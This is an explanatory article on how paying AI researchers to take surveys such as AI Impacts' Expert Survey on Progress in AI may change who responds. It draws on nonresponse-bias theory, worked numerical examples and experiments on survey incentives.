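# Paying AI researchers to answer surveys, and how payment changes who responds

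## How AI researchers are surveyed and why some surveys pay them

Surveys of AI researchers collect opinions on when machines will match human workers, how well or badly that will turn out, and which dangers to worry about. The answers come up often in debates about AI policy, since nobody can yet observe these events and researchers seem reasonably placed to guess. But most invited researchers never reply, so some survey teams pay those who do, typically $50. They hope payment will increase the number of replies and also attract researchers with no special interest in the risks of AI, who might otherwise delete the email. It is much harder to check whether payment attracts those researchers than whether it increases the number of replies.

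### From a list of names to a set of answers

No official register of AI researchers exists, so survey teams build their own lists from publications. Most machine learning research appears at conferences, and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) are among the most selective. Papers at both are peer reviewed, so having written one is rough evidence that someone does AI research, but not that they are good at forecasting.

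AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The first two rounds went only to authors at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents are those who remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

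The most detailed account of the procedure is for the 2023 round, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022, then found 20,066 email addresses by searching those papers, other AI publications and other sources. In early October they wrote to everyone to announce the survey and invite questions about it. The invitation followed, with a private link to an online questionnaire. Most people received it on October 15 and got four reminders before the survey closed on October 24. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the median time to 16 minutes by the team's estimate.

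Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked. The team heard back from 2,778 people, counting anyone who answered at least one question. The response rate was therefore 15% of the people successfully contacted. Dividing by all the addresses would give just under 14%, so it is worth checking which rate a survey reports. Someone whose invitation sits unread in a spam folder still counts as successfully contacted, and so as a person who did not respond.

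Survey researchers distinguish unit nonresponse, where a person answers nothing, from item nonresponse, where a person takes part but skips some questions or stops partway. There was very little item nonresponse in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents reached the end and that, on average, 96% of the people shown an ordinary question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, far fewer than the more than 15,000 who never opened it. Nearly all nonresponse therefore occurred while people were deciding whether to take part, which is the decision a payment can influence.

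Larger payments can't recruit researchers who are missing from the survey's list, because they never receive the offer. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 round thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the names. Survey researchers would call this a coverage problem.

### Nonresponse bias

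When 15% of the people contacted answer a survey, its results may be wrong because those people differ from the 85% who did not answer. This error is called nonresponse bias. In AI surveys, the usual concern is topic interest, meaning how much a person already cares about the future and the risks of AI. Researchers who worry about those risks may be keener to answer than colleagues who find the subject silly, and the survey would then exaggerate how worried the field is. This would be self-selection, which means that people decide whether to answer for reasons connected with what they would say.

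A commenter writing as "lilly" raised an objection in the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results. She argued that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about risk, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

The standard way to make this precise starts from the idea that nobody is simply a respondent or a nonrespondent. Each person on the list has some chance *p* of answering, which depends on the topic, the length of the questionnaire, the reward and so on. Each person also has an answer *y* that they would give if they took part. People with a high *p* turn up among the respondents more often, so the average answer among respondents comes out close to the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*. Subtract the true average of *y* across the whole list, and what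 remains is the bias:

bias of the mean ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / average *p*

The numerator is the covariance between a person's chance of responding and their answer. It is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if the two have no linear relation. The denominator is the average chance of responding, which corresponds to the response rate.

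Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to lilly with a hypothetical case that illustrates how large the bias could be. Around 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% chance on human extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano imagined that the true figure among all researchers was 20% and that these worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, though he thought a gap that large implausible. In the formula, this fits a response probability *p* of 0.30 for worried researchers and 0.10 for everyone else, which averages 0.14, close to the real response rate. If *y* is 1 for worried researchers and 0 for others, the average of *p* × *y* is 0.06 and the product of the two separate averages is 0.028, so the covariance is 0.032. Dividing that by 0.14 gives a bias of about 0.23, so the survey would report 43% instead of the true 20%.

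Now suppose a payment doubles everyone's chance of answering, to 0.60 and 0.20. The covariance and the average chance of answering both double, so the bias doesn't change. The survey gets twice as many respondents, but its estimate is still 43%.

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter in a report on surveys in the social sciences, cites Groves and Peytcheva's compilation of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias. The Pew Research Center once ran the same survey twice, first with its usual methods and a 25% response rate, then with a much longer effort that reached 50%. In 77 of 84 comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable. But a Belgian health survey with a relatively high response rate of 61% produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the national census did.

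The National Research Council also describes a bias similar to the one people fear in surveys of AI researchers. Americans who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys than those who don't, so surveys with low response rates tend to include too many volunteers. Statisticians usually correct a skewed sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Weighting fails here because volunteers are more likely to answer even within each demographic group. If concern about AI affected who responds in the same way, weighting the sample to match the field by country or seniority would not remove the bias either.

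A low response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't show how much there is, so one popular argument about ESPAI seems beside the point. Lilly noted that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Grace and colleagues answer that 15% is within the typical range for a large expert survey, and cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with very long invitation lists had lower rates. Both are right about the norms, but neither norm measures the bias. The bias also depends on *y*, which changes with every question, so the same 2,778 people could be a fair sample on when a robot will fold laundry and a skewed one on extinction.

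The simplest way to check for nonresponse bias would be to compare respondents' opinions with nonrespondents', but the nonrespondents' opinions are missing. According to *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, an assessment typically needs either an outside "gold standard" or rich information about everyone on the list. A health survey can sometimes use a census, but no archive holds AI researchers' private opinions about the year 2047. A survey team can still check respondent composition, the mix of people who answered, on visible traits such as employer, country and citations. Grace and colleagues did this for random samples of respondents and nonrespondents. However, the trait that matters most to the critics is topic interest, which the team can't look up on university web pages.

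The direction of the bias is also debatable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That need not contradict lilly, since a person can expect AI to advance very far and be frightened by that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods says that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, and that a handful wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. It also says that a few researchers don't take part because they dislike what they expect such surveys to lead to. AI Impacts considers both groups small.

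### Why AI Impacts pays

Paying respondents is meant to reduce this problem. Grace and colleagues write that they tried to raise the response rate in ways they expected to attract "broad participation not particularly correlated with opinion", and they give the $50 reward as their first example. Fifty dollars is worth the same to a researcher who fears AI as to one who doesn't. Someone who responds for the money has a reason to respond that doesn't depend on their views, so the more such people there are, the weaker the link should become between how likely researchers are to respond (*p*) and what they answer (*y*).

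The invitations were also designed to make it harder for people to choose the survey for its subject. The team described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and wrote to each author individually instead of letting the survey spread by word of mouth. But the emails linked to earlier ESPAI rounds and included some team members' names and affiliations, so a curious or well-informed recipient could work out the rest. Payment should still work on people who have guessed the subject.

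AI Impacts says it pays respondents both to get a high response rate and to reduce nonresponse bias, and much of the money it raises specifically for the survey goes to them. There is direct evidence that payment raises the response rate. The team decided to pay everyone in 2023 after a small randomized trial in which paid researchers answered more often. The claim that payment also reduces bias rests on an expectation about who the extra respondents are. That expectation is sensible, but the formula shows that a higher response rate alone does not confirm it.

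Christiano defended the survey but also saw a drawback to payment. He wrote that if pay is a large part of why people take part, their views have less influence on who responds, but academics and junior employees become more likely to respond. Fifty dollars for 16 minutes comes to nearly $190 an hour, which probably matters more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid scientist at a technology company. Payment could therefore make the sample more balanced in its interest in AI risk but less balanced in seniority or employer. Whether that improves the survey depends on which of these traits is correlated with the opinions it is trying to measure.

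### Forms of payment

ESPAI uses promised payment, which means respondents receive money or a gift card after they complete the survey. Surveys that use prepaid payment send it with the invitation, so people receive it whether or not they answer. A lottery payment gives respondents a chance to win a prize instead of a guaranteed amount.

The forms of payment differ greatly in cost. A promised reward of $50 each would have cost at most about $139,000 for the 2,778 people who responded in 2023. Sending $50 in advance to all 20,066 addresses would have cost just over $1 million, most of it going to people who never replied. With a lottery, the organisers can fix the total beforehand, however many people take part.

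Survey teams can also reward respondents by donating to charity on their behalf. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) offered respondents a choice, through an outside payment company, of a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities. Although the Mastercard was called prepaid, it was a promised payment because respondents received it after the survey. The options varied by country, and the invitation warned that in some countries only the donation would be available. For some people on the list, the $50 offer was therefore an appeal to generosity.

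## Theory: when a payment changes the mix of respondents and when it does not

When a survey team promises $50 to everyone on its list, some people would have answered anyway, and some will ignore the email whatever it offers. Others, the marginal respondents, will answer only if paid. Payment can change the mix of respondents only through them and through anyone put off by an offer of money. The survey team therefore needs to know whether marginal respondents care less about AI risk than people who would answer for nothing, and theories of survey participation differ on this.

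### Leverage-salience theory

*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) proposed that the same feature of a survey request, such as its topic, length, sponsor or reward, matters more to some people than to others. *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys* (Boyle, Berman and colleagues, 2019) summarises the theory with three terms. Leverage is how much a feature matters to the person deciding, valence is whether it encourages or discourages them from taking part, and salience is how prominent the request makes it. A feature has no effect on someone who never notices it, however much they would have cared about it.

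Two researchers might receive the same invitation to a 16-minute survey about AI that pays $50. One worries about the technology and is glad to be asked, so the topic has a lot of positive leverage for her, and she would answer without the money. The other thinks forecasting is a waste of time, so both the topic and the survey's length count against taking part. The $50 might change his mind.

To illustrate the theory, Groves and colleagues looked at how the effect of payment varied with community involvement. People who are involved in their communities already have a reason to help with a survey, so money should increase their participation less than it does for people who feel no such duty. Groves and colleagues found this pattern even though their indicators of leverage and salience were weak. The hope behind ESPAI's $50 payment is similar, that money will do more to recruit researchers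 who are not concerned about AI risk than those who are. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* stated a general version of this idea as a hypothesis for experiments, that money narrows the gap in cooperation between people who are interested in a topic and people who are not.

Marcus, Bosnjak and colleagues (2007), in *Compensating for low topic interest and long surveys*, suggest that people mostly use a rule of thumb to decide whether to answer a survey. One good reason is enough to make them agree, so a second attraction adds little.

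The survey team can also influence the mix through salience, by choosing how prominently the invitation features the subject. Featuring it prominently can attract people who care about it, and their answers probably differ from other people's. *Assessing self-selection biases in Facebook-recruited online surveys*, a study of advertisements for a COVID-19 survey, calls this "topical self-selection". AI Impacts left risk out of its invitations, which should make researchers who worry about risk less likely to respond for that reason. If this works, the payment has less self-selection to correct.

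Groves and colleagues concluded that serious error follows when people who weigh a feature differently also differ on what the survey is meant to measure. Differences in leverage alone do not bias the results. The covariance formula for nonresponse bias expresses the same condition.

Leverage-salience theory gives a reason to expect that payment will lower the share of respondents who are interested in the topic, but it doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't fix in advance how much weight people give to the payment or the topic. If a payment mostly attracted researchers who were already worried about AI, the theory could explain that just as easily. Those researchers might have meant to answer but been busy and needed a push, while their uninterested colleagues deleted the email before reaching the line about money.

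### Payment as a price and payment as a gift

In the economic account, a reward is pay for time. Singer, in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* (2011), argues that people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs, even if they judge quickly and on bad information. She counts benefits other than money. When interviewers asked people why they would join a hypothetical survey, some wanted to contribute to the research, some gave more self-interested reasons, and others mentioned features of the survey such as its topic or sponsor. But if the money works as a price, it should attract the people who put the lowest price on their time, who may not be the people bored by the topic.

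The economic account also supports paying selectively. In an earlier lecture, *Incentives for survey participation* (1998), Singer describes a dispute over "refusal conversion" payments, which go only to people who have already turned the survey down. Economists tend to argue that refusers should be the only ones paid, because their refusal shows that the survey is worth less to them or is more of a burden. Social psychologists object that this rewards people for being uncooperative and will annoy the cooperative ones if they find out. In an AI survey, paying only refusers would also let the team identify the respondents who held out until they were offered money and compare their opinions with everyone else's.

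Social exchange theory treats the reward as a gift. *Monetary Incentives in U.S. Government Surveys* summarises the sociologist Don Dillman's account, in which a small sum sent in advance as a token of appreciation places the request within a relationship of trust. The recipient then feels some obligation to return the favour. *Health in Germany*, an article about setting up a health panel, uses this idea to explain why unconditional payments often raise response more than conditional ones. This obligation should work best on people who dislike owing favours, a trait with no obvious connection to views about AI. However, ESPAI pays people only after they finish the survey, so they have no gift to return when they decide whether to take part.

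Singer and her colleagues tested whether people treat money as a price or a gift. They wrote to undergraduates at the University of Michigan, 125 for each version of the letter, asking them to agree to a 45-minute telephone interview. When the letter included a $10 cheque and called it "payment for your time", 64% agreed, compared with 51% when it called the same cheque a token of appreciation. This favours the view that people treat money as a price. But when the letter promised to send the $10 later, still as payment, only 45% agreed. Students who already had the cheque gained nothing more by giving the interview, so the price view doesn't easily explain why sending it early worked better, unless students doubted that the promised cheque would come.

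Interviewers then telephoned all the students, including those who had not agreed, and the final response rates were between 75% and 84% in every group, with no significant differences. ESPAI is an emailed survey without interviewers, so the figures from before the calls are probably the better guide to it. Singer also reports that reviews disagree about promised payment. One review of mail surveys found no significant gain, while her own team's review of 37 studies of telephone and face-to-face surveys found one.

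### Crowding out

Payment can also weaken a person's wish to help for its own sake, which economists call crowding out. Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) showed how this might make a small payment worse than none. Their working paper *Pay Enough* (1998) describes the experiments in detail.

In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa took a 50-question quiz resembling an IQ test. Everyone received a fixed fee for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three groups also got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. The group with only the fixed fee averaged 28.4 correct answers, the 0.1-shekel group averaged 23.1, and the 1-shekel and 3-shekel groups averaged 34.7 and 34.1. In the other experiment, pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs on a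 1% commission collected 154, and pairs on a 10% commission collected 219.

Gneezy and Rustichini think that offering people money changes how they understand a task. In their view, the unpaid students saw themselves as helping out, while the students who were offered money judged the pay too low for the effort. Marcus and colleagues similarly reason that mentioning a reward for a survey makes people ask whether it is fair, so a very small reward may put off people who would have responded if money had not been mentioned.

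The evidence for a drop below the unpaid level is not strong. The p-values for that comparison were about 0.09 in the quiz and 0.10 in the collection, which many researchers would not count as significant. Neither experiment involved a survey, but much of the drop in the quiz came from students who hardly tried. Of the 40 students on the lowest rate, 11 got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of the 40 who were unpaid. This brings the quiz closer to a survey, because those students had more or less decided not to take part, as most people invited to a survey do.

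Gneezy and Rustichini say that whether a payment is too small depends on what people compare it with. They give the example of a professor who has to move to a smaller office and might see an extra $200 a month as worse than no compensation. Fifty dollars for 16 minutes is unlikely to insult a student, but a highly paid industry scientist might see it as a trivial sum that turns a favour into a bad deal. Gneezy also warns, in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, that an incentive can succeed in the short term but weaken people's own motivation in the long term, which would matter for a survey that returns to the same field every year or two. Trials among academics give some idea of how often payment weakens motivation in practice.

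### A worked example

These theories differ on which people a payment influences, but the effect on the sample follows from simple arithmetic. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose that 10% of AI researchers are strongly interested in AI risk and 90% are not. The interested researchers put the chance of some disaster at 20% on average, and the others put it at 8%, so the true average for the field is 9.2%. Without payment, 30% of the interested researchers answer the survey and 6% of the others do. The table compares this unpaid survey with paid surveys under three ways researchers might react to a payment.

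| Invented scenario | Interested who answer | Others who answer | Overall response rate | Interested share of respondents | Average risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 30% | 6% | 8.4% | 36% | 12.3% |
| Payment adds 9 points to both rates | 39% | 15% | 17.4% | 22% | 10.7% |
| Payment doubles both rates | 60% | 12% | 16.8% | 36% | 12.3% |
| Payment mostly moves the interested | 50% | 7% | 11.3% | 44% | 13.3% |

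Adding 9 points to both rates produces almost the same overall response rate as doubling them. But adding 9 points reduces the error in the risk estimate from 3.1 points to 1.5, while doubling the rates leaves it at 3.1. A survey team could not tell from the overall response rate alone which of the two had happened.

To see why, compare the number of interested respondents with the number of other respondents. Their ratio equals the ratio of the two groups in the field multiplied by the ratio of their response rates:

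interested respondents ÷ other respondents = (10 ÷ 90) × (30 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.56

If payment multiplies the response rate of interested researchers by *a* and that of the others by *b*, it multiplies the ratio of interested researchers to others in the sample by *a* ÷ *b*. The interested researchers' share of the sample falls only if *b* is larger than *a*. Adding 9 percentage points to both rates lowers that share, because it multiplies the others' rate by 2.5 and the interested researchers' rate by only 1.3. In the last row, payment multiplies the interested researchers' rate by 1.67 and the others' rate by 1.17, so interested researchers are more overrepresented than they were without payment.

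The mix of respondents depends on the proportional change in each group's response rate, not the change in percentage points. Suppose 10% of researchers are interested, and payment raises their response rate from 30% to 40% and the other researchers' rate from 6% to 9%. The interested researchers' rate rises by more percentage points, but their share of respondents falls from 36% to 33% because their rate grows by a third and the others' rate grows by half.

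Another way to check the rule is to look at the researchers who answer only when paid. Out of every 1,000 researchers, 84 answer without payment, and 30 of those are interested in AI risk. If payment adds 9 percentage points to the response rates of both interested and uninterested researchers, it brings in 90 more people, of whom 9 are interested. That is 10%, the same share as in the field. If payment doubles both rates, 36% of the newcomers are interested, the same share as among those who answer without payment. If payment mainly raises the response rate of interested researchers, they make up 69% of the newcomers.

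If money appeals equally to everyone, which of these reactions is most likely depends on what "equally" means. Pforr, Blohm and colleagues (2015), in *Are incentive effects on response rates and nonresponse bias ... generalizable to Germany?*, point out that the same push on people's inclination to respond can change response rates by different amounts, depending on where those rates start. Statisticians often represent an equal push by multiplying everyone's odds of answering by the same number. If payment multiplies the odds by 2.5, the rates in the example go from 30% to 52% and from 6% to 14%, and the interested share falls from 36% to 29%. The share falls because the interested researchers were already fairly likely to answer, so their rate grew by a smaller factor.

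The dilution nearly disappears if few people of either kind answer to begin with. If 3% of interested people and 0.6% of uninterested people answer without payment, the same push raises those rates to 7.2% and 1.5%, and the interested share of respondents barely moves, from 36% to 35%. When response rates are low, then, money has to appeal more to the uninterested to dilute the interested share noticeably. Leverage-salience theory predicts this difference in appeal but does not guarantee it.

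The same rule covers crowding out, where the multiplier is below one. If payment offended some of the interested researchers and cut their rate from 30% to 25%, while the others stayed at 6%, the overall response rate would fall to 7.9%, but the average risk estimate would improve to 11.8%. If payment instead put off uninterested researchers who had been answering as a courtesy, and their rate fell to 5%, the estimate would worsen to 12.8%.

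The invented gap between 30% and 6% is large, and Christiano thought even a threefold difference between worried researchers and the rest was implausible. But Boyle and colleagues found signs of a gap about as big as the invented one when they asked nearly 2,000 American adults how likely they would be to answer government surveys on various topics. They estimated response rates of 58% among people who considered a topic very important and 13% among people who considered it not too important. The estimates are based on what members of a survey panel said they would do, converted into response rates with a rule of thumb from market research, so they show little more than that a gap of this size is conceivable.

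### Money selects people too

So far the example has distinguished researchers only by their interest in AI risk, but payment also attracts those who need the money more. Pforr and colleagues cite a literature review that found that people with low incomes or little education, young people and parents of dependent children were more responsive to survey payments. But of the 11 studies of sample composition that Singer discusses, four suggested that payment brought in more people from groups that surveys tend to miss, such as those on low incomes. Six found no significant effect, and one had mixed results.

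In a survey of the general public, attracting low earners is often an improvement, since they tend to be under-represented. It is less clear that doctoral students are under-represented in surveys of AI researchers. If they already respond at the same rate as their seniors, a payment that appeals mostly to students will unbalance the sample. The same goes for country, because $50 buys more where salaries are lower. Letting respondents give the reward to charity also changes who responds. *Earmarking donations to boost study participation* notes that people can find helping others rewarding in itself, so a donation may attract a well-paid scientist who would not bother to claim a gift card.

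Another invented example shows how this could introduce a bias. Suppose half the field are students and half are senior staff, and 10% of each group answer without payment. Payment raises the students' rate to 25% and the senior staff's rate to 12%, so students make up 68% of respondents. If both groups hold the same opinions on average, the change does not bias the estimate. But if students put the risk at 12% and senior staff put it at 6%, the true average is 9%, and payment raises the survey's estimate from 9% to about 10.1%. This 1.1-point error would cancel much of the 1.6-point improvement in the earlier example, where payment added 9 points to both rates.

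Income affects how much a $50 reward influences someone's decision to respond, so the reward biases the results if opinions also differ by income. Groves and colleagues set out the general form of this condition, which applies to any feature of a survey. It has to be checked for each question, because students and senior staff might agree about when AI will write a bestselling novel but disagree about whether it will take their jobs.

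Payment could still be worthwhile if it replaces a bias in how much respondents care about AI risk with a bias in career stage, because weighting can correct only the second by restoring the balance between students and senior staff. Weighting by career stage works only if the students who answer for $50 have similar views to the students who don't answer.

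## Experiments that vary payment and topic interest together

Leverage-salience theory predicts that payment will increase response most among people who don't care about a survey's subject. To test this directly, a survey team has to offer payment to a random part of its list and estimate how interested each person is in the topic, including those who never reply. It can then check whether payment increases response more among the uninterested than among the interested, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

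An interaction between payment and interest is harder to detect than the average effect of payment. Suppose a team splits its list into four equal groups: interested people with and without payment, and uninterested people with and without payment. To estimate the average effect, the team compares everyone offered payment with everyone not offered it. To estimate the interaction, it measures the effect separately for interested and uninterested people and subtracts one from the other, which doubles the standard error. The team would therefore need about four times as many people to detect an interaction of 5 percentage points as to detect an average effect of 5 points. An experiment can show clearly that payment raises the response rate but leave it uncertain whether the effect is larger for interested or uninterested people.

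### Groups with known interests

Groves, Presser and Dipko's *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004) sampled people whose interests the team could guess in advance, which gave a rough measure of interest even for people who refused. A teacher, for example, probably cares about schools whether or not she answers a survey about them. The study used five populations, including teachers and new parents, and surveys on five topics, so that only some people received a survey on a topic that concerned them. It also compared two payment conditions.

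The paper tested three predictions: that people would cooperate more often when the topic interested them, that money would narrow this difference, and that the difference would distort the survey's main results.

The first prediction has the most support. In *Effects of survey response mode, purported topic, and incentives on response rates*, Anderson, Jans and colleagues list the 2004 paper among several showing that people respond more when a topic interests or involves them. They also cite the 2004 paper for the second prediction, that payment weakens the effect of interest.

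The second prediction received less support in a follow-up study. *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (Groves, Couper and colleagues, 2006) deliberately tried to create bias by using survey topics that would appeal to some recipients more than others. It then tested whether payment raised participation disproportionately among the less interested, and reported mixed support for its hypotheses. If money reliably attracted uninterested people, experiments designed around differences in interest should have had a good chance of showing it, although they could still have missed a moderate interaction.

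Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI researchers, but it would not be hard to design. A team could select researchers who publish on AI safety and others who publish on other machine learning topics, then invite some of each to a survey about AI risk and the rest to a survey about, say, peer review. It could offer $50 to a random half of each of the four resulting groups. Publication records would give a rough measure of interest for everyone invited, including people who ignored the invitation.

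### Later tests with a lottery, cash and gift cards

Marcus and colleagues invited 2,152 owners of German-language personal websites to a web survey. They told some that it was about the motives and personality of people who run such sites, and others that it was about psychological aspects of internet use, which the researchers expected to interest this group less. They also randomly offered some people a lottery for two €25 bookshop vouchers, and some people personal feedback comparing their results with everyone else's.

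The response rate was 30.3% for the more interesting topic and 19.0% for the duller one. The lottery made little difference, with 24.9% responding when it was offered and 24.3% when it wasn't. There was also no clear sign that it helped more with the duller topic. The odds ratio for the interaction was 0.89, where 1 would mean the lottery worked equally well for both topics and a lower number would mean it worked better for the duller one. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.35, so there could be a fairly large difference in either direction.

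Personal feedback had the effect that theory predicts for money. It raised response to the dull topic from 16.7% to 23.5%, while response to the interesting topic went from 31.0% to 28.8%, a fall small enough to be chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. If the two topics stood for interested and uninterested people within one survey, interested people would be 1.9 times as likely as uninterested people to answer without feedback, but only 1.2 times as likely with it. So a reward can reduce the effect of interest on response if people want the reward enough. The lottery may have been too small to do this, since its two vouchers were worth roughly 20 cents for each of the few hundred people who answered in the lottery groups. Its result is weak evidence about the effect of a guaranteed $50.

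Cash had a much larger effect on American anglers. Anderson and colleagues sampled 4,000 licence holders from Washington, Oregon and California and randomly varied three things: whether the letter presented the survey as being about saltwater fishing or recreation in general, whether people replied by post or online, and whether the letter contained nothing, $2 or $5. The prepaid cash roughly tripled the odds of completing a short screening questionnaire, adding 23 percentage points to the response rate by post and 9 points online.

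The stated topic made no detectable difference at the screening stage, and the only interaction that Anderson and colleagues report as significant was between cash and replying by post. Topic did matter at the next stage, a longer questionnaire for people who had passed the screening. When the letter had mentioned recreation and contained no money, people replied more often by post than online, and cash removed that difference. Anderson and colleagues think this resembles the idea that payment offsets the effect of interest. However, only 224 people answered the longer questionnaire, and everyone invited to it had already agreed to take part once.

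The experiment was also a weak test of topic interest, as Anderson and colleagues partly acknowledge. Everyone on the list had a fishing licence, and fishing is a kind of recreation, so neither version of the letter was likely to bore many of them. A survey of AI researchers has a similar problem because nearly everyone on the list has some interest in AI, though not necessarily in its risks.

The study most like an AI survey in its procedure is Soszynski (2024), *Incentive Impact on Data Quality, Sample Composition, and Respondents' Topic Interest*. It describes an online survey that invited utility customers in the Mid-Atlantic United States by email and evaluated a programme that sends households reports on their energy use. The team first offered no payment, but too few people replied, so it offered later batches of customers a $5 electronic gift card, sent several days after they finished.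 Payment was therefore not randomly assigned. The response rate was 0.9% without payment and 3.0% with it.

Among respondents who had received the energy reports, 71% of the unpaid group had read all of them, compared with 57% of the paid group. The unpaid respondents were also more likely to agree that scarce energy supplies will be a major problem (69% compared with 55%). Both differences fit the idea that people who answer without payment care more about the subject.

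These figures can be used to estimate roughly who responded only because they were paid. If the two groups of customers were otherwise alike, about 31% of the paid respondents would have answered anyway. Since 57% of all paid respondents had read every report, only about 51% of those who answered because of the payment would have done so, compared with 71% of unpaid respondents. ESPAI's organisers hope payment has a similar effect on their survey.

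But the batches may not have been alike. The team took them from different parts of the customer file, and although Soszynski saw no order in the file that would bias the comparison, random assignment would have been a stronger safeguard. He also compared the groups on many questions, which makes some differences likely by chance. After he corrected for this, the groups differed significantly only in age and in their views on scarce energy. The difference in how many had read the reports was no longer significant. The two groups were similar in their satisfaction with the reports and in whether they had recently taken steps to save energy.

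The comparison also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many of all the customers had read their reports. Soszynski also cites Petrolia and Bhattacharjee's (2009) postal survey about ethanol fuel, in which payment increased the share of respondents who were less educated and less familiar with the topic. Together these studies make it more plausible that payment attracts people with less interest in the topic, but neither settles whether this is true of AI researchers.

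### Paid reviews of employers

Grace and colleagues explain why ESPAI pays its respondents by citing research on online employer reviews. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues start from the idea that people who love or hate their jobs will post reviews unprompted, while people with moderate opinions won't bother. A reward should draw in more people with moderate opinions and make the reviews more representative.

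Unlike a survey of AI researchers, their experiment could show what people would have answered if nobody could decline. They recruited 639 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, for a five-minute study that paid 20 cents. Each had a main job elsewhere. A randomly chosen group had to rate their main employer from one to five stars to collect the 20 cents, and nobody quit the study. The rest could decline and still be paid. The team also randomly varied the incentive for giving a rating: nothing extra, 5 cents, 15 cents, or one of three appeals to help other workers.

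| Condition | People who gave a rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Required to rate, no extra reward | 54 of 54 | 4.02 |
| Free to decline, no extra reward | 36 of 54 | 3.45 |
| Free to decline, 15 cents | 47 of 56 | 3.72 |
| Free to decline, general appeal to help others | 44 of 54 | 4.07 |

The 15-cent payment raised the share of people who gave a rating from 67% to 84%, a statistically significant increase. It also reduced the gap between their average rating and that of the people who had to answer, from a significant 0.57 stars to a non-significant 0.30. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that payment reduced the bias.

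The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Finding a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another does not show that the two gaps differ. The direct test would compare the paid and unpaid volunteers, but the paper does not report it. The paid volunteers' ratings were about 0.28 stars higher, and the paper's standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.25 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

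The 5-cent result adds to the doubt. The reward did not noticeably raise the number of people who gave a rating, but their average rating was 3.73, almost the same as with 15 cents. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that a reward can change who answers without changing how many do. This could happen if payment attracts some people and puts off others, but with about 40 ratings in each group, chance seems at least as good an explanation.

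Self-selection probably can't explain all of the original gap either. Even if all 18 unpaid people who declined had given their employers five stars, the unpaid group's average would have been 3.96, still slightly below the 4.02 in the group that had to answer. Perhaps the random assignment put more contented workers in one group, or perhaps people rate their employers differently when they have to answer. The paper's text gives a much lower average of 2.30 for the unpaid volunteers, but you get that figure if you count the 18 people who declined as zero stars.

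Among people who had to answer, those offered 15 cents gave almost exactly the same average rating as those offered nothing, so there was no sign that payment changed what people said about their employers. The general appeal to help others lowered the average by about a third of a star among people who had to answer, though this was only borderline significant. The appeal also attracted more people who liked their employers, which offset the harsher ratings and is part of the reason the final average in that condition looks unbiased.

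The field part of the research is much larger but not randomized. It covers 188,623 reviews that American workers posted on the website Glassdoor between 2013 and 2016. Glassdoor lets a new visitor see three items, such as salaries or reviews, and then asks for a review before showing more. Marinescu and colleagues compared reviews posted straight after this request with the others, which the researchers call voluntary. The reward was access to information, not money.

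Voluntary reviews were more extreme than prompted ones. After the team adjusted for age, sex, education and other traits, voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have one star and 4.3 points more likely to have five. The average rating differed by only 0.035 stars because the extra one-star and five-star reviews partly offset each other. Some industries still changed places in the rankings. For example, consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the voluntary ones.

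People who post straight after the demand may differ from other reviewers in ways the adjustment misses. Some of the "voluntary" reviewers had also seen the demand on an earlier visit. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that employers may encourage staff to post good reviews, which could explain why voluntary reviews leaned towards both extremes on Glassdoor but only towards low ratings on Mechanical Turk. They also mention a study by Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2016), in which the distribution of ratings stayed about the same after an American retailer began giving loyalty points worth 50 cents for each product review.

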